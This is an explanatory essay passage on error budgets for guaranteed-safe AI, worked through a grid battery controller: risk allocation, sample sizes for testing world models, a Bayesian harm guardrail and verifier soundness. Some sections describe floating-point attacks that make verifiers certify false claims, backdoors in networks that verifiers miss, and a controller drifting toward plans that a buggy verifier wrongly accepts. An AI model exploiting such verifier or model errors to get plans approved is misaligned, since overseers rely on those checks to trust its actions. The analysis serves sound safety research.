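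Dividing the risk by the number of steps also requires far more data than using a joint score. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) shows that, for T steps and a permitted failure probability α, a finite margin requires at least T/α − 1 recorded paths with the union bound, but only (1 − α)/α with a joint score. For periods of 1,000 plans and α = 0.001, the minimum is 999,999 recorded periods with the union bound and 999 with the joint score. If the controller made one plan per hour, each period would last about six weeks, and recording even 999 of them would take 114 years.

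*Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (Patil and Tanaka, 2021) tests the tree correction on 100 robot routes planned through randomly generated obstacles. Each route's collision probability was estimated from 100,000 simulated runs. The union bound had a mean absolute error of 40.59% relative to these estimates, and the best tree reduced this to 8.63%. A simple chain that links each time step to the next had an error of 10.25%. The chain took 0.18 seconds per route, compared with 2.41 seconds for the best tree and 46.83 seconds for the simulations. The planner only made sure that the intended positions were free of obstacles. The routes were therefore not designed for low risk, and these percentages don't apply to a budget of 0.001.

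Research on chance-constrained planning seems more reassuring. A chance constraint requires the planner to keep the probability of breaking any limit below a given total. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) measure excess caution as the permitted total minus the true probability of failure. The excess is zero if no two violations can occur together, such as when a vehicle can't hit two distant obstacles at once. They estimate that the excess is on the order of the square of the total, so they consider it very small for totals below 1%.

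For a total of 0.001, that would be an excess of around one in a million, which agrees with the figures for independent errors above. But the excess is larger if violations tend to occur together. If violations in all five lines of the budget always coincided, it would be 0.0008, most of the total. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) notes that planning with the union bound neglects correlations and becomes more conservative as the number of time steps grows. If an engineer checks a power line every second instead of every minute, a one-minute overload counts as 60 violations, although the grid is no more dangerous.

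The loose bound also affects which controller the engineers build. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) shows, in two vehicle-planning examples and one on managing a fishery, that the union bound overstated the risk of a given policy and that policies designed with it also performed worse than policies designed with the joint probability. In the grid example, the engineers might keep the batteries too full every evening, and calculating the risk more accurately afterwards would not recover the lost capacity.

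### Choosing the shares

Planners who use the union bound can divide the risk unequally. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) states that the individual risks only have to add up to at most the permitted total. Choosing the individual risks is known as risk allocation.

For example, suppose two power lines share a permitted overload risk of 1%, and the forecast error on each is normal with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. An equal split of 0.5% each requires 25.8 megawatts of spare capacity on each line. If one line is nearly full and the other almost empty, the planner can give 0.99% to the busier line and 0.01% to the emptier one. The busier line then needs 23.3 megawatts, and the emptier line needs 37.2, which it already has.

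*Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) calls equal shares of risk simple but generally conservative, and assigns no risk to constraints that can't affect the plan. Similarly, if the certified bound is zero, the battery engineers can divide that line's 0.0002 among the other four lines.

For the remaining lines, the best split depends on how much it costs to reduce each error. Suppose reducing the error on line i to its share e_i costs a_i/e_i, so halving the error doubles the cost. Testing roughly fits this assumption, because showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most e takes about 3/e tests with no failures. The constant a_i is then three times the price of one test.

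The cheapest split follows from asking whether a small transfer between two lines would save money. Moving a small amount d of the budget to line i saves about a_i × d/e_i², and taking it from line j adds about a_j × d/e_j². At the cheapest split no transfer saves anything, so a_i/e_i² must be the same for every line. The shares are therefore proportional to the square roots of the constants:

e_i = E × √a_i / (√a_1 + √a_2 + … + √a_n)

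where E is the total to be divided. For example, the engineers might have test programmes for four parts of the world model, with constants of 1, 4, 9 and 16. The square roots are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. Setting E to 1 gives these costs:

| Part of the model | a | Cost at an equal share of 25% | Square-root share | Cost at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 1 | 4 | 10% | 10 |
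| Demand | 4 | 16 | 20% | 20 |
| Batteries | 9 | 36 | 30% | 30 |
| Power lines | 16 | 64 | 40% | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 100% | 100 |

The square-root rule costs a sixth less than equal shares. Shares directly proportional to a would save nothing, since each part would cost 30 units, for the same total of 120.

The constants don't have to be very accurate. If the true constant for the power lines were 64 instead of 16, the shares in the table would cost 220 units, compared with 196 for the best split. A wrong constant wastes money, but the bound on harm still holds as long as each part meets its share.

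The rule requires a known cost curve, and several lines of the budget don't have one. For example, nobody can say what it costs to reduce the credence in a proof-checker bug from 0.0002 to 0.0001. A month of code review might find nothing and leave the engineers more confident, or it might find a serious bug and make them doubt the rest of the code.

Other lines may have a minimum that no spending can reduce. Searching more fault records won't reveal a kind of harm that has never occurred, and tests before certification can't cover later changes to the grid. If the smallest specification gap the engineers can demonstrate is 0.0003, they can't meet a share of 0.0002.

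They also can't express their ignorance by entering a very large constant. If they replaced the 16 in the table with 10,000, the rule would assign 94% of the total to the line they know least about, without any evidence that the error is within that share. They can use the rule to divide money among tests whose costs they know, but only after deciding by some other means how much of the 0.001 to leave for everything else.

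## Testing the world model: what samples can bound

World-model error looks the easiest to measure of the four errors outside the proof, because the engineers can compare the model's predictions with what happens on the grid. How much data they need depends on what they count as an error and how much doubt about the test the budget can allow for.

### What counts as an error

Suppose the world model gives a range for every quantity, such as a demand of 400 to 520 megawatts at six o'clock, and the verifier proves that a plan is safe for all values in those ranges. The proof then applies to the real grid as long as every real outcome stays within its range. An error is an outcome outside its range, such as a demand of 530 megawatts. Engineers can find errors in the meter readings without waiting for an outage. If the probability of at least one error in a period is at most e, the world-model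 line of the budget is also at most e.

A probabilistic model is harder to test. If it gives a 1% chance of demand above 520 megawatts, one evening at 530 doesn't contradict it. Its error is the difference between the distribution it predicts and the real one. Only the difference in the probability of violating the specification matters for the budget. But to estimate that difference directly, the engineers would have to let violations happen.

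They could instead estimate the total variation distance, which is the largest gap in probability over all events, but this takes an enormous amount of data. Even for a single harmless event with a probability of about one half, such as a peak above the median, estimating the frequency to within 0.0002 at 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.0002², or about 24 million periods.

For a continuous quantity, no amount of data can bound the distance between the model and the real distribution without further assumptions. Suppose real demand only takes one of a trillion values, while the model spreads its probability smoothly over the whole range. The distance between the two is 1, because the model gives those trillion values a total probability of zero. Yet 100,000 readings would almost certainly look the same under both. The case is artificial, but an engineer can exclude it only by assuming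 something about the shape of the real distribution. A model made of ranges avoids the problem, since each plan either produces an error or doesn't.

### The number of error-free plans

The provisional share of 0.0002, spread over 1,000 plans, allows an error rate of 2 in 10 million per plan. If the real rate is p and plans are independent, n plans in a row are free of errors with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the engineers need a test that a model with a rate of 2 in 10 million would pass at most 5% of the time:

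(1 − 0.0000002)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20) / 0.0000002 ≈ 15 million

At one plan per hour, testing 15 million plans would take about 1,700 years. A single error during the test would raise the required number to about 24 million.

Even with a clean test of this size, the 5% chance of passing a bad model far exceeds the whole budget, and the engineers have to pay for it out of the same line. They might keep 0.0001 for the possibility that the test misleads them and 0.0001 for the error rate per period. Counting whole periods, they then need

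(1 − 0.0001)^n ≤ 0.0001, so n ≥ ln(10,000) / 0.0001 ≈ 92,000

This is 92,000 periods without an error, or 92 million plans. An equal split isn't the cheapest, because the required number grows in inverse proportion to the error rate but only with the logarithm of the chance of being misled. The best split gives over nine tenths of the share to the error rate:

| Error rate per period | Chance that a bad model passes | Error-free periods | Error-free plans | Time at one plan per hour |
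|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.05 | 15,000 | 15 million | 1,700 years |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 92,000 | 92 million | 10,500 years |
| 0.000183 | 0.000017 | 60,000 | 60 million | 6,800 years |

Counting periods allows errors within a period to be related in any way, as long as different periods are independent. A thousand similar grids could collect 92,000 periods in about ten and a half years. But if one cold spell produces errors on all of them, they provide much less evidence than a thousand independent grids would.

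The engineers also can't rely on old records alone to test the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, so good average predictions don't establish that the resulting decisions are safe. If the model overestimates one battery's capacity, for example, the controller will use that battery heavily, because plans that do so look better than they are. If a human dispatcher rarely drained the battery, the old records would show almost none of this error. The engineers can reuse records of sunshine, since the controller doesn't affect the weather, but they need to test the batteries under the controller's own plans.

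If the engineers fix the model after an error, they need to test the corrected model on new data and restart the count. They will have chosen it partly because it fits the old data.

### Treating confidence as credence

The 0.0001 allowed for a misleading result is a property of the test. To turn it into a credence that this model is bad, the engineer needs a prior, meaning the credences she held before the test about the model's error rate.

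If she considered every error rate between 0 and 1 equally likely before testing, the two numbers are almost equal. After n clean periods, her credence that the rate exceeds e is (1 − e)^(n+1), which is about 0.0001 for the 92,000 periods.

The answer depends on the prior. Suppose she gave equal credence to a rate of 0.00005, which is acceptable, and a rate of 0.00011, which is slightly too high. A model with the acceptable rate would pass the test 1% of the time, and a model with the higher rate would pass 0.004% of the time. After a clean test, her credence in the higher rate would therefore be about 0.4%, forty times the number in the budget.

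This excess is less serious than it looks, because a rate of 0.00011 is barely over the limit. The sum in the budget counts every misleading test as a certain error, but a model that errs in most periods would almost never pass the test. An engineer who holds the uniform prior can skip the split and directly calculate her credence in an error in the next period, which is 1/(n + 2) after n clean periods. About 5,000 clean periods are therefore enough for 0.0002.

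So the same prior that justifies reading the test's 0.0001 as a credence also makes most of the 92,000 periods unnecessary. The remainder still amounts to 570 years of hourly plans. The prior is also hard to defend as a description of what anyone knows about a demand model. All these figures assume that the test periods resemble those in which the controller will operate. If the model fails only in a kind of winter that comes once in fifty years, testing it on a thousand grids for a few mild years won't reveal the failure.

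### Errors over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues use the formula (1 − ε)^n to turn an error probability per step into a safety probability for n steps. Errors don't have to be independent for this to work if ε limits the probability of an error at each step given everything that has happened so far. By the chain rule, the probability of n steps without an error is the product of n conditional probabilities, each of which is at least 1 − ε.

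If ε only limits the overall probability of an error at each step, the formula can fail. Suppose a factory runs a furnace without notice during exactly one randomly chosen plan in every period of 1,000, causing an error. Each plan then has a 0.001 probability of an error, and the formula gives a 37% chance of a period without one, when the real chance is zero. The union bound, 1 − nε, correctly gives zero as the minimum. The chain-rule argument doesn't apply because the probability of an error, given none so far, rises during the period and reaches 1 if the first 999 plans run without one.

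For the grid's share, with ε at 2 in 10 million and n at 1,000, the two formulas differ by only 0.00000002. But an engineer who has only counted errors in a sample has estimated the overall error rate, so she can justify only 1 − nε.

The simulation lemma from reinforcement learning extends this reasoning to probabilistic models, for which it isn't clear what a "wrong" step would be. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over the next state is within a total variation distance of ε from the real one. Then for any policy, the probability of any event over n steps differs between model and reality by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is at most nε.

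To see why, suppose we run the model and the real grid side by side from the same state. The total variation distance between two distributions is the smallest probability of a difference that we can achieve by coordinating a random draw from each. So while the two runs agree, we can coordinate the next step so that they separate with probability at most ε. A violation can occur in one run and not the other only if the runs have separated, which happens within n steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

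The lemma more often appears as a limit on the error in total reward. If each step can contribute up to 1 to the total, an early separation can affect all later steps, and the error can reach ε × n(n − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This form matters if the specification limits the expected hours without power instead of the chance of any outage. With the same ε and 1,000 hourly steps, the error could be as large as 0.1 hours.

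Both versions need ε to hold in every state, while samples only show the average error in the states the system has visited. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that has trained in the main corridor and then identifies a rarely visited shortcut as a good route. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts there. The average error in the corridor doesn't measure the model's error on such a route, and the planner is likely to choose the route because the model is wrong about it.

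### Gaps measured on robots

Engineers can also measure how far reality departs from the model and widen the model by that amount. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) describes a procedure for robots that bounds the gap between simulator and hardware with at least a chosen probability. Adding this bound to the original model gives an uncertain model, which the paper proves is an accurate representation of the system. Engineers can then design and verify the controller in simulation, and need the hardware only to measure the gap. The paper demonstrates the procedure on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a shared laboratory of small wheeled robots.

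For the battery controller, the measured gap might be the difference between predicted and actual demand. The chosen probability would enter the budget as the world-model error, and the verifier would handle everything else. The approach makes good use of a small amount of hardware testing, but the sample-size arithmetic above still applies. A simple way to set the gap is to record N differences and take the largest. If the next difference comes from the same distribution, the average probability that it is larger is at most 1/(N + 1). Reducing that average to 2 in 10 million takes about 5 million recorded plans, and bounding the probability at that level with 95% confidence takes about 15 million.

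The sim-to-real gap also depends on the conditions in which it is measured. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) found that its method could distinguish environments by their gaps. Similarly, a gap measured in a mild coastal town might understate the gap in a mountain town.

A single gap for all conditions has to be wide enough for the worst one. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) instead calculates a gap that depends on the system's state and the controller's input, which would allow a larger margin when the batteries are nearly empty than when they are half full. But this gap is between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator. The controller's guarantee carries over to real use only if the simulator closely resembles reality, so the budget would still need a number for the distance between the simulator and the grid.

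A learned world model usually compresses the world into a smaller set of states, and the abstraction error bounds how far its transitions and rewards can differ from the real ones. Delgrange cites work in which researchers trained models and measured this error, and he expects future verifiers to issue one certificate for the model's quality and another for the specification. He writes that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative, and that many assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored set of states. A controller that keeps learning violates the fixed-distribution assumption, because each new policy leads it to different parts of the environment.

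### A bound from many possible theories

Instead of testing one model, engineers could keep every theory that fits the data reasonably well and judge each action by the theory that predicts the most harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds on harm in this way. Nobody knows which theory is correct, and the majority could be wrong. But if the correct theory is among those kept, the harm it predicts can't exceed the highest prediction, so an action that is safe enough under the most cautious theory is also safe enough under the correct one.

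The plausibility of a theory is its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigned to the observed data. The simplest result assumes that observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. Under these assumptions, the posterior concentrates on the true theory as data accumulate. After some finite number of observations, the true probability of harm is at most the probability under the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. The result doesn't give that number, so an engineer can't tell whether she has reached it.

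Bengio and colleagues' main bound for data that are not independent does give a usable probability. It relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however long the system runs. They explain this with a stock whose price is 1 divided by that posterior. Nobody can expect to profit by holding the stock, so the probability that its price ever rises by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

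The method then ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as the true theory is in the set, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns to an action is an upper bound on that action's true probability of harm.

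In the grid budget, this bound would replace the certified bound and the world-model error, which together are allotted 0.0004. The engineers could reserve 0.0002 for δ and reject any plan for which a theory in the set predicts more than a 2 in 10 million chance of harm. Over 1,000 plans, that limit adds up to 0.0002, and δ brings the total to 0.0004. A single δ covers the whole period, so the engineers don't need to divide it by the number of plans.

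The guarantee is hard to use when the true theory has a low prior. If that prior is one in a million, α has to be below 2 in 10 billion, and a theory with almost no support could be enough to rule out a plan. If the prior is zero because nobody thought of the true theory, the guarantee no longer holds. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But the closest theory might describe ordinary evenings very well and still underestimate the risk on the coldest ones. More data won't correct this if all the available theories underestimate that risk.

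The experiment tested the bounds on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and receives a random reward. The game "explodes" if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable actions are also the most dangerous. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, and the agent played 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the predicted harm over all theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

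The theorem applies in this game only if α is below 1/1,024. At larger values, the estimate still exceeded the true risk much more often than the theory guaranteed, but most of these overestimates were for less dangerous actions. A guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true harm probability was 0.5. An engineer who checked only how often the bound held would have missed these underestimates, which matter most.

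Even the guardrail given the true reward rule allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 0.1 per action. Taking 25 actions at that level of risk would cause an explosion in 93% of episodes. The risk limit for each plan therefore has to be low enough to keep the total risk acceptable over the whole period.

The researchers could calculate the posterior exactly because the game was so small. A real system would approximate it with a neural network. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio considers it good news that such approximations can converge to the true posterior with more computing power, without needing unlimited data. But this convergence doesn't bound the error of the network that the engineers actually have. If that network underestimated the probability of harm from every plan by 1 in 10 million, the total for the period would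 be too low by 0.0001. The agent that proposes the plans might also learn to find those for which the network's estimates are wrong. Bengio and colleagues list correcting for such errors as an open problem, so the bound doesn't yet supply a number for the budget.

### How complete the model has to be

If sampling can't reach 2 in 10 million, the engineers need reasons to trust the model that don't depend on counting errors. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if successful:

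| Level | World model | Example for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain the assumptions | A controller that has learned from old dispatch records |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts demand and power flows |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against human-made ones | A learned demand model that gives enough credence to the utility's own model |
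| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Equations for demand and batteries that engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A model of line heating that provably never understates the temperature |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A rule that the controller never orders a battery to charge and discharge at once |

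One system can combine several levels. The model of the grid's power lines might reach level 4, but demand depends on what people do, so the best the engineers can get for demand is probably an audited model at level 3. Even with a perfect theory of physics, they would not know how many electric heaters there are in the city. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a toxic molecule, whose effects depend on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physics alone.

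Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that models of this quality are out of reach for the most serious AI threats, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and the world models behind them will be rough approximations. He accepts that formal models could give rough estimates of failure rates, but doubts that a weaker guarantee would be much easier to get than a strong one. He suspects that proving with even 50% confidence that a DNA synthesis machine will do no harm would require nearly the same detailed simulation of the machine and its surroundings as proving it with almost complete confidence.

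Ammann, the director of Safeguarded AI, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model must be sound but need not be complete. Everything in it must be true, but it can leave a lot out. A model that only puts the temperature below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50, even though it can't predict the exact value. Dickson holds that predicting whether a virus is harmful requires simulating the entire human body. Ammann would instead check whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell, which requires modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. This test would raise some false alarms, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

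The reply works better for the grid than for the virus. If errors in the demand forecast are normally distributed, a range that covers half of them extends 0.67 standard deviations on either side of the forecast. A range that misses only 2 in 10 million extends 5.2 standard deviations. The stronger guarantee needs a range almost eight times as wide, but it uses the same equations and no additional detail, contrary to what Dickson expects for DNA.

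But this assumes that the normal curve holds far beyond anything the engineers have observed. If they know only the standard deviation, the general limit (Chebyshev's inequality) requires 2,236 standard deviations for the same error rate, and no useful plan would be safe over such a range. The strong guarantee therefore requires much better knowledge of rare events, but not a more detailed model.

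Steve Omohundro, one of the framework's authors, gave a different answer in the discussion of Dickson's post. He argued that known physics already describes everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers can design systems to make proofs about them feasible. Another commenter objected that engineers don't derive their models from fundamental physics. They use approximations that work in one application, rely on higher-level measurements, and build in large margins against the effects they can't model. A utility would probably model its demand this way. This approach supports wide ranges, but the evidence for those ranges is again mostly past measurements.

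In a comment on Ammann's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic of the approach, called "risible" her central claim that sound models could be precise enough to prove anything useful, and asked for a demonstration project. He also thought that monitoring the system in use, which Ammann recommends as a further defence, would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That objection applies to a claim of certainty, but an error budget already allows for the possibility that the model is wrong, so it makes sense to monitor for errors in it.

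His request for a demonstration is harder to answer. Ammann names electricity grids as a good fit because the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate. She considers the approach less suitable where outcomes depend on individual people whose behaviour doesn't average out. Her example of a successful abstraction comes from a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot, whose simulator represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulator was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but she notes that it has no certified limit on its error.

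For the battery controller, the engineers can look for physical limits that rule out events too rare to appear in the samples. A house can't draw more power than its main fuse allows, so the sum of the fuse ratings is an upper limit on household demand, whatever the weather or the residents' habits. Fuses can still fail and records of them can be wrong, but a utility can inspect both. Households almost never draw their maximum all at once, so the limit may be many times the real peak. The engineers can run the verifier to check whether any plan is safe at that level of demand. If none is, they need a narrower range, which they have to support by counting the world model's errors.

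## Searching for bugs in verifiers

Engineers can look for errors in a verifier without observing the grid, which makes many bugs easy to find. Once the known bugs are fixed, engineers will find it much harder to estimate how likely a particular certificate is to be false.

### Designed and undesigned error

Designed error is the chance of a false result that a method allows by construction. For example, a statistical verifier could simulate the battery controller in the world model for n deployment periods and certify it if none of them contains a violation. A bad controller might pass by luck. The sample-size calculation is the same as for the world model. With a certified bound of 0.0002, keeping the chance of a lucky pass below 0.0001 takes about 46,000 simulated periods. If a computer simulates one period per second, this takes 13 hours, whereas a similar test of the world model on the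 real grid would take thousands of years. Lowering that chance to one in a million takes about 19 hours. The engineers could then test 100 versions of the controller and still keep the total chance of a lucky pass at 0.0001. They can enter 0.0001 directly in the verifier's line, with the earlier caution about treating a confidence level as a credence.

Undesigned error comes from mistakes in building the verifier, such as a bug in the checker, the compiler or the arithmetic. It can also come from the encoding, which translates the model and the specification into the verifier's input language. A verifier that produces proofs has no designed error, because everything it proves is true if it works as intended, so its design gives no number for its line of the budget. Statistical verifiers have undesigned error too. If a bug made the simulator draw the same random numbers for every period, the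 46,000 simulations would amount to a single test.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | Method | What it gives the error budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | Nothing |
| 1–3 | Ad hoc, standardised or randomised tests | Examples of failures |
| 4–5 | Fuzzing, in which a program generates inputs to make the system fail | Examples of failures |
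| 6–7 | Probabilistic methods that would cover every input if they ran forever | A guarantee only in the limit |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time | A bound, usually with a designed error |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including formal proofs | A bound with no designed error |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | A bound with no designed error |

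The statistical verifier in the example comes closest to level 8, and a formal proof reaches level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people only have to understand the program that checks the proof. But the scale ranks methods by the safety they would provide if successfully implemented, so a level 9 verifier with a rounding bug is still at level 9. The scale doesn't measure undesigned error, so engineers have to look for it separately.

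### Rounding errors in neural-network verifiers

If the battery controller uses a neural network to choose its plans, the verifier has to prove something about that network. Most such verifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers usually run it with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used this difference to refute a verifier's guarantees about ordinary trained image classifiers. The verifier, MIPVerify, certified for certain images that no small change to the pixels would alter the classification. Jia and Rinard first darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification. Finally, they made tiny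 random adjustments to the changed image, mostly too small to matter in exact arithmetic, until rounding errors changed the classification.

They tried this on 64 images with five implementations of the network's arithmetic, and refuted the verifier's claim in 82 of the 320 cases. The number of refutations per implementation ranged from 8 to 32 out of 64, and was highest for a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors.

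Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, a verifier that uses looser bounds and can fail to prove true claims. It certified none of the darkened digit images, so the looser bounds protected it from this attack. But when they designed the network themselves, they got CROWN to certify a false claim too.

A verifier can handle its own rounding correctly and still be wrong about the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) builds on the fact that the order of floating-point operations affects the result. In standard double precision, adding 1 to 2^53 gives 2^53 again, because the exact sum needs one more bit than the format can hold. So a computer working from left to right gets 0 for 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, but 1 for 2^53 − 2^53 + 1.

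Szász and colleagues hid sums like this in a network that recognises handwritten digits. When the sum gave one result, the network worked normally and classified 98.11% of the test images correctly. When it gave another, a backdoor changed the answers and accuracy fell to 0.11%. One version of the network failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time but worked when it received them in batches of ten. The grid equivalent would be a controller that is safe when it evaluates ten plans together but unsafe when it evaluates them one at a time.

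They then tested ten configurations of eight verifiers with four kinds of backdoor:

| Backdoor responds to | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of operations, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of operations, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of operations, hardest | 10 of 10 |

The hardest backdoor didn't activate in any of the eight computing environments Szász and colleagues tried, so missing it had no visible consequences there. The precision backdoor activated as designed. They also ran an older attack by Zombori and colleagues, which exploits numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation software and misled three of the eight configurations that completed the test.

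These errors belong in the verifier's line of the budget, because M(B) refers to the controller that runs. A proof about an idealised controller can be correct while its conclusion is false for the deployed code. If the engineers also entered the difference as world-model error, they would count it twice.

### Wrong answers in a competition

Each year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares many tools on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools entered in 2026 and that the main track had 3,373 problems. Of these, 69 concern networks that plan power flows on an electricity grid, with limits on line loads and voltages.

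For each problem, a tool can report that it has proved the property, produce a counterexample or give no answer. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. With these scores, a tool gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 16, whereas the battery controller's budget allows only 1 in 5,000.

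| Tool | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples | Properties credited as proved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 |
| ACT | 10 | 799 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 204 |
| CORA | 1 | 878 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 |
| Five other tools | 0 | 632 to 1,947 |

The middle column includes errors other than false proofs. Agate's author reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, an error that wouldn't lead anyone to trust an unsafe network. Some of ACT's errors weren't false proofs either. In a benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance, three tools solved all 186 problems and found 47 violations. ACT found 46 of them and gave three wrong answers, so at most one of the three can be a false proof.

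False proofs can also go unnoticed. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling, and its author calls its safety claims unsound. The organisers nevertheless credited it with proving 204 properties and recorded only two errors. On an image-generation benchmark, it was credited with nine proofs, one more than either of the two leading tools. A verifier's low error count is therefore weak evidence that its method is sound.

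Some problems in the competition are better suited to finding false proofs. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that standard search methods have difficulty finding. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into neural networks, and half the puzzles have a solution. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore scoring such problems against the known answers, which would catch a false proof even if no other tool found the counterexample.

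This year the organisers also stopped accepting counterexamples that break a property only if its limits are relaxed slightly. Under the old rule, a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. A counterexample must now break the exact property on a reference implementation, although the organisers don't penalise near misses. But the reference implementation also rounds, and a network that fails only on different hardware could still pass.

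### Logic solvers and proof checkers

Many verifiers rely on a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The battery engineers could use one to search for a permitted level of demand at which the plan overloads a line. If the solver correctly reports that there is none, the plan is safe in the model. The dangerous bug makes the solver report no solution when there is one.

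Researchers look for such bugs by fuzzing, which means generating large numbers of formulas and either comparing two solvers' answers or building formulas whose answers they already know. Fuzzing has exposed soundness bugs in widely used solvers, including Z3. If two solvers disagree, one is wrong, but the comparison misses mistakes they share. Arithmetic is again a weak point. Jia and Rinard point out that SMT solvers can in principle reason exactly about real or floating-point numbers, but the ones used on neural networks at the time gave up this exactness for speed.

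Proof assistants offer stronger protection. They help people or AI systems write formal proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A bug in the search for a proof can waste time but can't get a false theorem past a correct kernel. But the kernel can also have bugs, and the developers of Rocq (formerly Coq) keep a public list of critical ones. A bug that lets someone prove a contradiction could be used to certify any battery plan, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

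### Why bug counts don't give a probability

α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP, gave one recorded wrong answer among 3,165, a rate of about 0.0003. It is misleading to compare this rate with the verifier's 0.0002 share of the error budget, although the two numbers look close.

The organisers and participants chose the problems to compare tools, partly for their difficulty, so the problems are not a random sample of the certificates that a battery controller will request. One benchmark, which uses vision transformers (a type of image classifier), leaves out nearly all problems with known counterexamples, and its authors warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. A tool can't give a false proof of a property that is true, so a clean record on such problems is poor evidence of soundness. Jia and Rinard found 82 failures in 320 cases, but that rate is unrepresentative in the opposite direction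 because they looked for images at the edge of what the verifier would certify.

Developers also fix the bugs that people find. Agate's developer has since corrected the counterexample bug and improved the tests, so the count of 955 applies to a version that nobody needs to use. A solver with hundreds of reported bugs may be safer than one that has no reported bugs but hasn't been tested properly. The engineers need to know how many bugs remain and whether they affect this certificate.

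Finally, the controller may exploit the remaining bugs, just as it can exploit errors in the world model. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts one in a million of the plans that the controller might propose. If the controller proposes one plan each time, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in 1,000 plans is about 0.1%. But it might instead generate 1,000 candidates each time and choose the cheapest one that the verifier accepts. A plan that ignores a real limit is often cheap, because it can use capacity that doesn't exist. If wrongly accepted plans are always the cheapest, the controller avoids carrying out a bad plan only if the verifier wrongly accepts none of the million candidates, so the chance of at least one bad plan rises to 63%.

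This doesn't require the controller to intend to deceive the verifier. Jia and Rinard found their failures close to the boundary of what the verifier would accept, and a controller that minimises an objective function will often push its plans towards that boundary.

### What reduces the doubt

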